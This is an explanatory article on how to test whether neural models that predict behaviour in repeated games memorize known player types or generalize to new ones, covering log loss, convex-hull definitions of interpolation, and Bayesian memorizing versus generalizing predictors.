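# Interpolation and extrapolation in neural models of behaviour: how to test which one a model is doing

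## What a behaviour predictor is and what the question asks

A behaviour predictor is a model that reads a record of past actions and events and gives a probability for each possible next action. The record may come from a person playing a game, someone using a computer, a simple bot or another AI system. Researchers usually train a neural network on sequences from many individuals, then apply it to individuals who were not in the training data. People tend to call the prediction interpolation if the new individual falls between the known cases and extrapolation if it falls beyond them. Several quite different abilities can produce a good score on new individuals, so a good score does not show which of these the model can do.

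### Predicting the next action

Much of the research uses small repeated games, where the record is clean and each player has only two or three possible actions. The standard example is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect in each round. In a typical version, two cooperators earn 3 points each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator earns 4 while the cooperator gets nothing. Within a round, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

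For each round $t$ in training, the network receives the record up to that round and outputs a probability for each action in round $t+1$. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) to raise the probability of the action the player actually took. The training data don't include what kind of player produced the record or what the player wanted. Kolumbus and Noti (2019), in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games*, compared the task to language modelling, in which a network predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. They also noted that, unlike in language, any sequence of actions is allowed in a game, and nobody knows in advance whether the actions have a structure that carries over to new games.

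The two dominant designs are the recurrent network and the transformer. A recurrent network reads one round at a time and keeps a running summary, its hidden state, which it updates after each action. *Predicting human decision making in psychological tasks with recurrent neural networks* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2020) used a very small one, with two layers of five units each, on 8,257 nine-round sequences from eight published prisoner's dilemma studies. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps the earlier events available and, for each prediction, computes how much weight to give each of them.

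The average behaviour of a population is much easier to predict than an individual's successive choices, but predicting the individual can be more useful. Kolumbus and Noti illustrate this with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Across a population, heads and tails come out about even, so a perfect forecast of that average doesn't help a player beat an opponent who repeatedly plays three heads and then three tails. The player can beat that opponent by using a predictor that follows the individual's choices.

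### Negative log-likelihood

The quantity that training pushes down, and that most tests report, is the negative log-likelihood (NLL), also called log loss or cross-entropy. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened, averaged over predictions:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(a_t \mid \text{record before round } t)$$

where $a_t$ is the action the player took in round $t$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the model gave 90% to the action that occurred, that prediction costs 0.105 nats. A 50% guess costs 0.693. If the model gave only 10% to what happened, the cost is 2.303, so confident mistakes weigh heavily. For a sense of scale, the better networks of Kolumbus and Noti averaged around 0.42 on two-action games that they had not trained on, and picked the right action about 79% of the time.

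A predictor usually can't achieve zero loss. Even if it knows the exact rate, its average loss is 0.325 nats per action for someone who cooperates at random 90% of the time, and 0.673 for someone who cooperates 60% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. A loss of 0.68 is therefore very poor for the first player and nearly perfect for the second. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by reporting regret, the extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the true probabilities. That only works when the experimenter built the players, because nobody knows the true probabilities for a human being.

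### Adapting to one individual with fixed weights

After training, the model's weights stay fixed, but its predictions still change as the record grows. The model adapts to the sequence it is reading through its internal activity alone, which is called in-context learning. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) gives a practical example from predicting what a computer user will do next. If the user opens a calendar and sees a meeting at 2 p.m., that detail should shape the next predictions. It may appear only once, so there is no time to retrain the model.

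The ability arises from the way training is organised. Genewein and colleagues described a loop of four steps:

1. Reset the network's memory.
2. Draw a data source at random, for instance a coin with some bias.
3. Generate a sequence from it.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the log loss on that sequence.

At the start of each sequence, the network has no information about which source produced it, so it can lower its average loss only by using the early part of the sequence to improve its predictions of the rest. With enough training, a flexible enough network approaches the best possible predictor for the sources it trained on.

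In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) separated what a behaviour predictor learns about everybody, which is stored in its weights, from what it infers about one individual, which it computes afresh from that individual's record. Their network, ToMnet, predicted the behaviour of simulated agents moving around a small grid. They trained separate copies on different "species" of agent, some of which nearly always repeated one favourite move, while others were far more erratic. A copy trained on the repetitive species treated a single observed move as strong evidence about the next one, while a copy trained on the erratic species gave it less weight. Each copy also predicted new members of its own species better than members of other species. A model therefore learns how to interpret a record from its training population, and that interpretation can be wrong for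 an individual from outside that population.

A model can adapt to an individual without a label identifying them. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained sequence models to play the prisoner's dilemma against randomly generated opponents, each defined by five probabilities of cooperating (one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round). The models received only the history of play, yet within a single game of 100 rounds they settled on a good reply to their particular opponent.

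### Two known types and two new players

In the simplest case that can go wrong, the training data contain two behaviour types in equal numbers. A behaviour type is one rule or tendency that generates action sequences, and here it is a single rate of cooperation. One type cooperates 90% of the time and the other 10%, both at random and regardless of what the partner does. After training, the model reads the record of a player who cooperates 60% of the time, and then of one who cooperates 98% of the time. The model could do at least four things.

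The model could pick the nearest known type. The 60% player's record contains more cooperation than defection, so the model would treat it as a 90% player that happened to defect more than usual, and would keep predicting about 90% however many times the player defected.

The model could average the known types while it is unsure between them. Before the first move each type is equally likely, so it would predict 50%, the average of 90% and 10%. A model that gave the cooperative type a probability of 0.625 would predict 60%, since 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.1 = 0.6. That forecast reflects only uncertainty about which of the two known types the player is, though someone who saw it alone might conclude that the model had understood the 60% player. The forecast will move away from 60% as the record grows and one type becomes more likely.

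The predictor could fit an in-between rate. For a player who cooperates 60% of the time, its forecast would then move towards 60% and still be there after a hundred rounds, and for one who cooperates 40% of the time, it would settle near 40%. To do this, the predictor must treat the rate as adjustable. Training did not reward that, because every training player was one of two kinds and sorting them was enough.

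The model could also follow a rate beyond the known range, and only the 98% player can test this. Picking and averaging both stop at 90%, because no mixture of 10% and 90% exceeds 90%. A model that fits in-between rates might stop there too, if it learned to interpolate only between the two endpoints. To predict this player correctly, the forecast has to rise above the rate of the most cooperative type in the training data.

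Real networks can differ in this way. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on coins of every possible bias, then tried to convert them into predictors for a mixture of just two coins, one that came up heads 20% of the time and one that did so 80% of the time. Retraining the weights achieved this, but putting an optimised prefix in front of the sequence did not fully do so. Their experiment went from fitting to sorting, the reverse of the example, so it does not show what a network trained on two types will do with a third. It does suggest that whether a network sorts or fits depends on its weights, and that more input will not necessarily change it.

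### Why "interpolation" is too coarse a word

In everyday use, the first three responses all count as interpolation. Dubois, Hupkes and colleagues (2019) remarked in *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* that authors rarely define extrapolation formally. They offered a simple rule, under which a test case is extrapolation if at least one of its features is larger or smaller than anything in training, and interpolation otherwise. Researchers dispute where that boundary should lie in realistic data. But any such boundary classifies the player, not the model's response, and the 60% player is inside the training range whether the model mistakes the player for a familiar type, hedges between two types or works out the right rate.

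Dubois and colleagues also gave a reason to distrust predictions outside the range of the training data. Infinitely many functions agree everywhere inside that range and disagree beyond it, so the training data alone cannot select the right one. The same argument has some force inside the range when the data are sparse. For example, infinitely many rules agree about players at 10% and 90% but disagree about everyone in between. People who say that a model "merely interpolates" may therefore be assuming that it predicts correctly between its training points, which nobody has checked.

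### What depends on the answer

Suppose someone uses the predictor to decide whether to trust a new partner. If it picks the nearest type, it predicts that the 60% player will defect in one round out of ten, when that player actually defects in four. For the 98% player, it predicts 90% cooperation. This is only eight percentage points off, but it means predicting five times as many defections as actually occur, which matters if the user is watching for defection.

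The remedy also differs. A model that can fit the new rate needs a longer record. A model that is averaging may look better or worse for a while as the record grows. A model that can only sort will not improve with a longer record, so it needs different training data or different weights.

Ordinary test scores can hide all this. Lin and colleagues split their sequences at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, so the test sequences came from the same pool of experiments. A network that had only learned to sort people into familiar kinds could do well on them. *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI* (2026) makes a related distinction between predicting a new person's behaviour in a game the model was trained on and predicting behaviour in a new game.

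Holding out whole players makes prediction harder. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network on games among 30 of 43 competition bots, and repeated this with ten different splits. It predicted 69.1% of moves in games between training bots and 55.7% in games between held-out bots, where guessing would give about 33%. Most of the drop came from not having trained on the bot being predicted, since accuracy was still 67.4% when only the opponent was unfamiliar. Accuracy on held-out bots was well above chance, so something the network learned carried over to them. We can't tell what from accuracy alone, because some held-out bots may have played like bots in the training set.

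The 60% and 98% players are also realistic. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared small open language models with people over 100 rounds. People who kept the same partner cooperated 56.1% of the time on average, with wide variation between individuals. Two of the models, Gemma and Falcon, stayed above 87%, and Qwen cooperated in every round. Someone could easily apply a predictor trained on people to such a player, and its training data might contain few similar examples. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports a sharper gap, with no language model's cooperation rate falling within the 20% to 50% found across human studies. That gap depends on the set-up, though. In Gao and Raffo's comparison, the average for people who kept the same partner was also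 outside that range, while people whose partners kept changing cooperated 28.5% of the time. Phi, another of the language models, was within the range too, cooperating 28% of the time with a fixed partner.

AI players also change from one version to the next. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 language models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%. Across successive generations, the rate fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's small models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's Flash models. A predictor trained on last year's models may therefore face a new type of player after a routine upgrade. A single cooperation rate may not be enough to describe that player. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, cooperated more than half the time through the first nine rounds but never in the tenth and last.

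In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) found a difference of this deeper kind in rock-paper-scissors. They used an automated search to find short programs that predict each type of player, then tested each program on the other types, refitting its parameters each time. Even after refitting, the human program predicted language models worse than their own programs did, and the language models' programs predicted humans worse than the human program did. The human program tracked how often the opponent had played each move, while the programs for the stronger language models also tracked which moves tended to follow which. Refitting the human program's parameters could not make it track those sequences, so even a model that fits new rates perfectly could predict these players less accurately.

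## Deciding which behaviours the training data cover

Anyone testing a behaviour predictor first has to choose coordinates, the measurements that determine whether a new individual counts as inside or outside the training data. The player who cooperates 60% of the time falls between the 10% and 90% players only because the example measures nothing except the cooperation rate. If that player also answers every defection with a defection, and neither training type does, the player is new in a way that the cooperation rate doesn't measure. *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework* (Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues, 2025) likewise recommends first working out whether a scientific data set calls for interpolation, extrapolation or both, because the answer often determines which methods are suitable.

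### The convex hull

The usual boundary is the convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains all the training points. In two dimensions it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. A point $x$ lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points $x_i$, with no negative weights:

$$x = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Suppose two numbers describe each player: how often the player cooperates after the partner cooperated, and how often after the partner defected. The training data contain a cooperator at (0.9, 0.9), a defector at (0.1, 0.1) and a reciprocator, who mostly copies the partner, at (0.9, 0.1). Their convex hull is a triangle. A new player at (0.7, 0.4) is inside it, because that point is a weighted average of the three, with weights of 0.375 on the cooperator, 0.25 on the defector and 0.375 on the reciprocator.

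A contrarian, who mostly does the opposite of what the partner just did, is at (0.1, 0.9). The only weights that produce this point are 1 on the cooperator, 1 on the defector and −1 on the reciprocator. Because one weight is negative, the contrarian lies outside the region the training data cover. With more dimensions, a computer can run the same check by searching for valid weights, as in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020), and the point lies outside if none exist.

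Yet each of the contrarian's two rates, taken alone, is within the range of the data. The feature-by-feature rule of Dubois and colleagues draws a rectangle around the data, so the contrarian falls inside it. The convex hull always fits within that rectangle, so the two boundaries differ only on players whose features are each in range but whose combination of features is outside the hull, and so it is useful to label these players separately.

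### In high dimensions, nearly everything is outside

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, defined interpolation as prediction inside the convex hull of the training data and argued that new data almost never fall there with more than about 100 dimensions. They started from a theorem about points spread evenly at random through a $d$-dimensional ball. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point lies in the hull of $N$ earlier ones goes to 1 if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$ and to 0 if it is below. That threshold is about 50 points for 20 dimensions and about 11 trillion for 100, though these figures are only rough guides because the theorem concerns the limit. The hull is so hard to fill because most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)*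 (2020) had already concluded that high-dimensional data require extrapolation even when the test data come from the same source as the training data.

The problem can persist even when data have few underlying degrees of freedom, as real data do. Balestriero and colleagues tested points on a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions. The number of training points needed still grew exponentially with the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the whole curve. They also measured the share of test images that fell inside the hull in three standard collections, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR and ImageNet (both photographs). That share fell towards zero as they included more pixels, long before they reached the full image.

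Balestriero and colleagues also tested a trained network, ResNet-18, which turns each image into 512 numbers before classifying it. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull of the training images. With 20 numbers, 26% were inside, and with 30, only 1% were. They concluded that being outside the hull is a poor guide to whether a model will fail, since networks classify such images well.

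The problem is worse for records of behaviour. If 1 stands for cooperation and 0 for defection, a player's 100-round record is a corner of a 100-dimensional cube, and no corner of a cube is a weighted average of other corners. Any record that isn't an exact copy of a training record is therefore outside the convex hull of the training data, even if it comes from the 90% cooperator that the model trained on. Exact copies are rare, since even that player's most likely record, unbroken cooperation, occurs about once in 38,000 games. Applying the hull test to raw records would label almost every new record extrapolation, so the test would be uninformative.

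### The reply from latent space

The standard reply is to look for interpolation in the underlying structure of the data rather than in the raw inputs. François Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* explains the success of neural networks by the manifold hypothesis, which holds that natural data lie on a low-dimensional, usually curved, surface within the space of possible inputs. Averaging the pixels of two handwritten digits usually gives a smudge, but a path along the surface turns one digit into the other through shapes that all look like digits. On this view, a network interpolates along the surface, in what researchers call a latent space, and can generalise only to inputs close to its training data.

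In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) tested this reply. He trained image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and took the 128 numbers in each network's last layer before the decision. A second network, an autoencoder, compressed those numbers to 2, 4, 8 or 16 values and then reconstructed them. The classifiers kept their original accuracy on reconstructions from 8 values, and sometimes from 4. In those few dimensions, nearly all the test images were inside the hull of the training images.

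Compression can hide whether a point is outside the hull of the data, though. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, each of which is outside the hull of the rest, and plotted them in two dimensions using eight popular methods. None of the plots preserved this property. A two-dimensional cluster plot of players is therefore poor evidence that a new player is inside the training data. Unlike such plots, Bonnasse-Gahot's method includes a check that the compressed values still carry the information the classifier needs. But his result also depended on how many values he kept. When he kept 16, only about half the test images were inside the hull.

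That half-and-half split let Bonnasse-Gahot test whether being inside the hull or being close to a training example better predicts a correct classification. Closeness was the main factor, while the effect of hull membership was inconsistent across networks and datasets. The networks usually classified an image correctly if it was just outside the hull but close to a training example, and they were at risk of misclassifying images inside the hull that were far from any example.

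The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Balestriero and colleagues showed that falling outside the convex hull of the training data is useless as a warning sign in raw or high-dimensional coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot showed that most data of the same kind can fall inside the hull when the coordinates are few and relevant. Both found hull membership a poor guide to performance. Neither tested a new kind of data, since their test images came from the same collections as the training images. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, regards the dispute as a stand-in for the question of whether networks understand anything, and thinks the lack of shared terms has confused it.

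Calling a model's generalization "local" also means little unless we specify how far from the training data it extends. In a 2017 Keras Blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*, Chollet called deep networks' generalization local and concluded that no amount of data would let one turn a product description into working code, but networks now do this routinely.

### Odd and even numbers

Gary Marcus's identity task shows that a model can perform perfectly on its training data and still have learned the wrong rule. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus trained small networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers from input to output. A network mastered the task when trained on all 1,024 numbers. When trained only on the even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, it copied those correctly but failed on the odd ones. Given ten ones, for example, it output nine ones followed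 by a 0. Changing the number of hidden units or layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples didn't help.

This happened because training changes each weight by a product of several factors, including the activity of the input unit that the weight comes from. The last input unit was always at 0, so its weights never moved from their random starting values. The last output unit had its own weights, so nothing learned at the other nine positions carried over to it, and it was correct whenever it gave 0. Marcus granted that the network's answer was a reasonable inference from the examples, and said only that people make a different one.

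Marcus defined the "training space" by feature values. An item is inside it if each of the item's feature values occurred somewhere in training, in any combination. His definition also depends on how the experimenter encodes the items, and that dependence turned out to be strong. Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018), in *Extrapolation in NLP*, repeated the task with five digits. A plain linear network failed on odd numbers, with a mean squared error of 0.99, but each of four modifications brought the error below 0.0001.

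One modification swapped the codes for 0 and 1, so that the last input was always active and training changed its weights. Mitchell and colleagues called this a cheap hack. Another used a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, so what it learns about copying one digit also applies to the last. A third converted the five binary digits into the single number they represent. On that scale, 7 lies between 6 and 8, both of which the network had seen, although as a string of digits 7 ends in 1, a value the last digit never took in training.

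Changing coordinates doesn't bring every case inside the range of the training data. If the largest training example is 30, the number 31 is still outside. A straight-line fit handles it, but common nonlinear networks do badly outside the training range. *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units* (2018) reports that when such networks were trained to reproduce numbers from −5 to 5, their errors rose steeply beyond both ends of that range.

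Encoding matters in the same way for categories. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) describes a task in which AA and GG are good words, AG is a bad one, and the test words use Y and Z, letters absent from training. A network with a separate input unit for each letter cannot generalize to the new letters, while one that represents letters by shared features partly can. Likewise, a behaviour predictor that gives each action, game or player type its own symbol cannot generalize to new ones.

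Marcus's experiment shows that the tester has to look for features that never varied in training, because a model can score perfectly on other items and still fail when those features change. The failure took little to repair, so the experiment doesn't show that networks can't extrapolate.

### Choosing coordinates for behaviour

Return to the two types who cooperate at random, 10% and 90% of the time. A new player ignores the partner and repeats a fixed pattern of two cooperations and one defection. Whether this player is inside depends entirely on the coordinates:

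| Coordinates | Training players | New player | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw 100-round record | Corners of a cube | Another corner | Outside, like every new record |
| Cooperation rate | 10% and 90% | 67% | Inside |
| Cooperation rate, and how often a defection follows a defection | (10%, 90%) and (90%, 10%) | (67%, 0%) | Outside |
| Parameter of the generating process (a fixed random rate) | 10% and 90% | No value fits | Outside |
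| Learned representation | Depends on the network | Depends on the network | Unknown before training |
| Named category, "ignores the partner" | Both belong | Belongs | Inside |

Summary statistics such as the cooperation rate are easy to compute for any record, including a human one, but they hide differences they don't measure, as the second and third rows show. They are also noisy. A player who cooperates with 90% probability in each round will cooperate at least 98 times in about one out of every 500 games of 100 rounds, so 5,000 training records of such players should include about ten of these games. A player with a true rate of 98% would then seem to be inside the training data if judged by observed rates, even though that true rate is higher than any training player's.

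The parameters of the generating process avoid that noise, and they are the best choice when the experimenter built the players. The five cooperation probabilities that Weis and colleagues drew for each opponent are an example. But such parameters can only describe players from the family the experimenter had in mind, so a player from outside that family has no position in the parameter space.

Learned representations reflect what the network actually uses, but using them to decide which behaviours are familiar is circular. A network that mistakes the 60% player for a 90% player may well represent the two similarly, and a tester relying on that representation would count the 60% player as familiar because of the network's error. It's safer to label the test items beforehand by other means and use the representation afterwards to find out why a prediction went wrong.

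Using named categories is the crudest option, but often the only one available, for instance when the data consist of matches between competition bots. If each bot is its own category, every new bot counts as outside the training data, even if it plays like the bots already there, whereas with broad categories almost everything counts as inside.

### Labelling the test items

Once the coordinates are fixed, the procedure has three steps.

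1. List every dimension along which behaviour or its setting can vary, including those that stayed constant in training. Besides the player's own tendencies these include the partner's behaviour, the payoffs, the coding of the actions and the length of the record.
2. Mark which values of each dimension occur in training, where the gaps are, and which combinations of values occur together.
3. Give each planned test item one of four labels before looking at any scores.

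It is easy to forget that training data cover a limited range of sequence lengths. In *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026), every network trained on modular arithmetic problems of up to 10 symbols failed on much longer ones, while every network trained on up to 20 symbols succeeded, although the rule was the same. Likewise, a predictor trained on nine-round games may encounter new behaviour in round 40, even from a familiar type of player.

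The three-player triangle can illustrate the labels:

- Same type: a fresh record from one of the training types, such as another game by the reciprocator at (0.9, 0.1).
- In-between: a type absent from training whose parameters lie between those of training types, such as the player at (0.7, 0.4).
- Recombined: a type whose parts all occurred in training but never together, such as the contrarian at (0.1, 0.9).
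- Outside: a type with a value beyond the trained range, such as a reciprocator at (0.98, 0.02), or with a feature that never varied in training, such as a habit of always defecting in the last round.

Some items fit two labels. A player at (0.3, 0.8) has two in-between rates, but their combination lies outside the triangle. If the model fails on this player, we can't tell whether the rates or their combination caused the failure, so a first test should leave such items out. For in-between and outside items, it is also useful to record the distance to the nearest training type, because Bonnasse-Gahot found that distance predicts errors better than which side of the boundary an item is on.

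Whether an item is labelled inside or outside the training data also affects how many times to train the model. Kutz and colleagues fitted a noisy curve with 1,000 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All of them fitted the training range about equally well, but over a wider range their typical error varied from about 29 to 185. A single training run is therefore weak evidence of how well a model predicts outside items, and picking the best of several runs is misleading.

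Nobody knows the process that generates human behaviour, so labels for people's behaviour have to be provisional. The setting is usually known, so the tester can hold out a payoff table, a game length or a way of matching partners and label those exactly. One option for labelling people is to fit a simple model to each person's record, such as a cooperation rate for each possible outcome of the previous round, and use the fitted values as coordinates. Running the same fit on simulated players with known rates shows how much of the spread in the fitted values is noise. It also helps to label each person under two or three sets of coordinates and rely mainly on the people whose label doesn't change.

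A person whose fitted values lie beyond those of all the training players by more than noise can explain is outside the training data in at least that respect. But matching the training players on every measured dimension doesn't rule out a difference on an unmeasured one, so "same type" is a much weaker claim about a person than about a bot.

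## Writing down what a memorizing and a generalizing predictor would say

When the experimenter built the players, we can calculate exactly what a memorizing predictor and a generalizing predictor would forecast for each one, before training any network. Labelling a player as in-between or outside doesn't give us these forecasts. The memorizing predictor, which only sorts, is the ideal predictor that treats every sequence as coming from one of the training types. The generalizing predictor, which fits new rates, is the ideal predictor that allows any member of the wider family from which the training types came. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) gives both in a general form and measures how close trained transformers came to each.

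### One rule, two priors

Both predictors follow from Bayes' rule, which converts a prior (how probable each type was before the record began) into a posterior (how probable it is given the record). Let $w$ stand for a type and $s_{1:i-1}$ for the actions before round $i$. Then

$$p(w \mid s_{1:i-1}) = \frac{p(s_{1:i-1} \mid w)\,p(w)}{\sum_{w'} p(s_{1:i-1} \mid w')\,p(w')}$$

so a type gains probability if it made the observed actions more likely than the other types did. Each type also has its own forecast for the next action, $f_w(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1})$, and the best overall forecast is the average of these, weighted by the posterior. If the prior gives equal probability to each training type and none to anything else, that average is the memorizing predictor:

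$$M(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1}) = \sum_{w \in \mathcal{T}_{\text{train}}} p(w \mid s_{1:i-1})\, f_w(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1})$$

If the prior is instead the distribution that produced the training types, $\mathcal{T}_{\text{true}}$, the sum becomes an integral over the whole family, and the result is the generalizing predictor:

$$G(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1}) = \int p(w \mid s_{1:i-1})\, f_w(s_i \mid s_{1:i-1})\, dw$$

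$M$ has the lowest possible expected loss on fresh sequences from the training types, and $G$ has the lowest possible on types drawn at random from the whole family. A network that minimised its training loss perfectly would therefore become $M$, so it is rather surprising that trained networks ever resemble $G$.

### The two-type example in numbers

Take the 90% and 10% types again, in equal numbers. A cooperation is nine times as likely from the 90% type as from the 10% type, and a defection is nine times less likely. Each cooperation therefore multiplies the odds for the 90% type by 9, and each defection divides them by 9. After $k$ cooperations in $n$ rounds, the odds are

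$$\frac{9^k}{9^{\,n-k}} = 9^{\,2k-n}$$

After 6 cooperations in 10 rounds, the odds are $9^2 = 81$ to 1 that the player cooperates with probability 0.9 rather than 0.1. The memorizing predictor therefore assigns cooperation a probability of (81 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) / 82, or 0.89.

The generalizing predictor needs a family, and two hand-picked types don't determine one. The simplest choice is that each player has some fixed rate and that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand. The integral then reduces to

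$$G = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

which is the observed share of cooperation after adding one imaginary cooperation and one imaginary defection. At 6 of 10 this is 7/12, or 0.58.

| Cooperations so far | Odds for the 90% type | Memorizing forecast | Generalizing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 9 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| 5 of 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 of 10 | 81 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| 60 of 100 | about 10¹⁹ | 0.90 | 0.60 |
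| 90 of 100 | about 10⁷⁶ | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| 50 of 50 | about 10⁴⁸ | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The odds depend on how many more cooperations than defections the record contains, not on the share of cooperation. For a player who cooperates 60% of the time, this surplus grows by about one every five rounds, and each increase of one multiplies the odds by nine. So the memorizing predictor averages the two types when the record is short and settles on the nearest one as the record grows. The same predictor produces both behaviours, which looked like different responses when we introduced this player.

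More evidence doesn't correct the mistake, because Bayes' rule only compares the types in the prior. The 90% type would produce exactly 60 cooperations in 100 rounds only about twice in 10¹⁵ games, but the 10% type would do so far more rarely, so the posterior favours the 90% type. In the long run, the memorizing predictor's loss on this player is about 0.98 nats per action, which is worse than guessing.

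Some histories don't help tell the predictors apart. For a history of 5 out of 10, both forecasts are 0.50. For 90 out of 100, a typical record for one of the training types, the forecasts differ by less than 0.01, so ordinary test scores hardly separate the predictors.

A record of 50 cooperations in 50 rounds does separate the two predictors, with a memorizing forecast of 0.90 and a generalizing forecast of 0.98, but the generalizing forecast now depends on which rates the prior allows. If the prior allows only rates between 10% and 90%, the forecast at 6 of 10 is still 0.58, but at 50 of 50 it falls to 0.88, slightly below the memorizing forecast. This version can fit any rate between the trained ones but can't match the player who cooperates 98% of the time. The tester should report the prior with the result, and should also calculate a version with the narrower prior if the question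 is whether the model goes beyond the trained range.

### The regression experiments behind the comparison

The comparison goes back to *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023), which used linear regression in place of behaviour. Each task was a hidden list of eight numbers, $\mathbf{w}$. The transformer received up to 16 pairs of a random input $\mathbf{x}$ and a noisy output $y = \mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{x} + \varepsilon$, and predicted the output for each new input from the pairs before it. All the training sequences came from a fixed pool of tasks, whose size the experimenters varied. They then tested the transformer on new data from the pool's tasks and on tasks outside the pool.

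Here the memorizing predictor estimates the hidden list by averaging those in the pool, with weights that fall off quickly as a task's prediction errors grow:

$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_M = \frac{\sum_i e_i\,\mathbf{w}^{(i)}}{\sum_i e_i}, \qquad e_i = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \big(y_j - \mathbf{w}^{(i)\top}\mathbf{x}_j\big)^2\Big)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, an ordinary least-squares fit pulled slightly towards zero:

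$$\hat{\mathbf{w}}_G = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top \mathbf{y}$$

With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformer's errors closely tracked those of the memorizing predictor, and it did well on the pool but badly on new tasks. With larger pools it moved towards ridge regression, much faster than the memorizing predictor did. To find a threshold, Raventós and colleagues gave the transformer more sequences per task without adding tasks. For pools of 1,024 tasks or more, the extra data made its predictions less like ridge regression below a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768), and more like ridge regression above it.

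They also tested tasks along the path between two pool tasks, rescaling each blend to a typical size. With 32 pool tasks, the transformer did as badly as the memorizing predictor at the midpoint. With 1,024 it beat that predictor but not ridge regression, and with 32,768 it matched ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues tested whether the transformer only seems to generalize because it memorizes its tasks imprecisely. They blurred the memorizing predictor by replacing each memorized task with a range of nearby ones, and chose the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still outperformed the blurred predictor.

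The threshold varies, so a tester can't simply look it up. It was about 2,900 tasks for a smaller transformer, and it rose roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowered it but made predictions worse. None of these experiments involved behaviour, so we can't tell which side of the threshold a behaviour predictor is on by counting behaviour types.

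### A single number for where the model lies

Wurgaft and colleagues summarised the comparison in one number. Let $h$ be the trained model and $d$ a measure of distance between two sets of predictions. The relative distance is

$$d_{\text{rel}} = \frac{r+1}{2}, \qquad r = \frac{d(h,G)-d(h,M)}{d(G,M)}$$

The relative distance is 0 if the model's predictions equal the generalizing predictor's and 1 if they equal the memorizing predictor's. Suppose a model gives 0.70 at 6 of 10, and distance is the absolute difference between probabilities. The model is then 0.117 from the generalizing forecast and 0.190 from the memorizing one, and the two forecasts are 0.307 apart. So $r$ is (0.117 − 0.190) / 0.307, or −0.24, and the relative distance is 0.38. The model's prediction lies between the two forecasts, somewhat nearer to the generalizing one.

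The trouble starts when a model is not between them:

| Model's forecast at 6 of 10 | Distance to memorizing | Distance to generalizing | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0 |

A model that gives 0.20 scores 0, a perfect score for generalizing, even though it is further from the generalizing forecast than the memorizing forecast is. A model that ignores the record and always gives 0.50 also scores 0 here, but at 50 of 50 it scores 1, a perfect score for memorizing.

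Wurgaft and colleagues note that their measure assumes the model lies on a line between the two predictors, and that it can leave the range from 0 to 1 when that assumption fails. They considered such cases fairly rare and clamped the values to that range. For the urn and classification tasks, they used a symmetrised Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. With that distance, the model that gives 0.20 would score about −1.1, a clear sign that the assumption had failed, but clamping would turn the score back into a perfect 0. They also left the earliest part of training out of their analysis of when models switch, because otherwise even an untrained model would seem to generalize.

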